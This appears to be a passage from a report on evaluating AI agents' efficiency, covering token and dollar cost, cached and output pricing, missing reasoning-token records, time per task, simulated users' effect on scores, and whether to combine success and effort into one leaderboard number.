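Even within one harness, the result can depend on the unit used to measure effort. Liu and colleagues found in TAE-Bench that token use follows the number of generation rounds more closely than the number of calls, so an evaluator should report both counts. Vats and Golev note that one turn may include different numbers of model calls in different harnesses, so a count of turns can't replace either.

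An agent that uses fewer tokens can still cost more, because token prices differ between models. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used 0.55 million tokens per coding task and cost $0.70, while GPT-6.2 Sol used 1.31 million and cost $0.33. Their index scores were 36 and 37. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier for tokens on three of eight benchmarks but for dollars on only one.

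Providers also price tokens by kind, charging less for cached input (input they have recently processed and stored) and more for output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's spending at the list prices of Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of its tokens but 26.8% of its cost, while output made up 3.6% of its tokens and 53.6% of its cost. Halving the cached input would cut the tokens by 45% but the bill by only 13%. If evaluators publish separate counts for each kind of token, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

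A model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens that the user never sees, and some logs omit them or include them in the output count. Treating missing reasoning tokens as zero understates an agent's token use, while adding them to an output count that already includes them overstates it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* requires evaluators to identify missing records instead of counting them as zero. Artificial Analysis, in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, excludes attempts with missing data from the average. This is better than assuming zero, but it can still bias the average if long attempts are missing data more often.

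The time a task takes depends on the provider as well as the agent. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists an output speed of 52 tokens per second and 42.7 minutes per task. If the 42.7 minutes covers only token generation, a provider that served the model twice as fast would halve it with no change in the model's behavior. The actual delay matters to customers whatever its cause, but an evaluator comparing models should also report the number of output tokens or, where possible, run the models on the same hardware.

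Two figures called "time per task" may measure different things. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the figure for its general index, it covered only the time a model spends generating tokens. The coding index measures the whole run, including the time tools take.

### Changing the simulated user

In conversations, the simulated user can affect the results as much as the harness does. *UserProxyBench* (2026) paired the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its average success score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), changing the simulated user raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on retail tasks from 57.0% to 80.7%. Rankings were more stable than scores, so a comparison is safer when every agent talks to the same simulated user.

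But a shared simulated user can still be unrealistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, the models tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back.

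These studies mainly concern success and behavior, but simulated users can also distort efficiency scores. Suppose one agent asks for three missing details in a single message and another asks for them one at a time. With real customers, the second agent would take two more turns. If the simulated user gives all three details in its first message, neither agent has to ask, and they look equally efficient. In *UserProxyBench*, disclosing information too early was the simulated users' most common fault, and it barely affected the success score.

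### One score or several

An evaluator must also decide whether to combine success and effort into one number. A combined score gives a clear ranking, which helps people without time to study several charts. It also makes efficiency hard to ignore. When the figures are separate, readers can rank agents by success alone, and developers have less reason to improve efficiency.

Any combined score, including RideWay's, sets one trade-off between success and effort, but users don't all want the same one. A company that runs an agent overnight may not care whether a task takes 10 minutes or 30, but a customer waiting in a chat window will.

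A simple formula can also contain a trade-off that few people would choose. Dividing cost by the index would rank GPT-6 Luna first among the 26 coding agents. If the index were a plain success rate, Luna would cost about $0.73 per success but fail about three tasks in four. An operator would want it only if failures were harmless and easy to detect.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began reporting cost, time and output tokens per task separately, beside its general index. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 56 at $1.78 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, a difference in cost that the index alone would not have shown. The coding index lists each reasoning setting in a separate row, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that the agent with the highest index is not necessarily the best for every kind of work. The index is still the most prominent number, so efficiency remains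 easy to overlook.

For a public leaderboard, separate figures with a frontier chart seem the better choice, because readers have different needs. A combined score makes more sense for an operator that knows what a success is worth. The operator can multiply the success rate by that value and subtract the cost. If a success is worth $20, agent C from the earlier example does better, with a net value of $7 per task at its $1 budget, while D's best is $6. If a success is worth $100, C's best is $42 and D's is $50. The two agents break even when a success is worth $50. A leaderboard could publish this break-even value beside the separate figures, so that readers who know roughly what a success is worth to them could also rank the agents.
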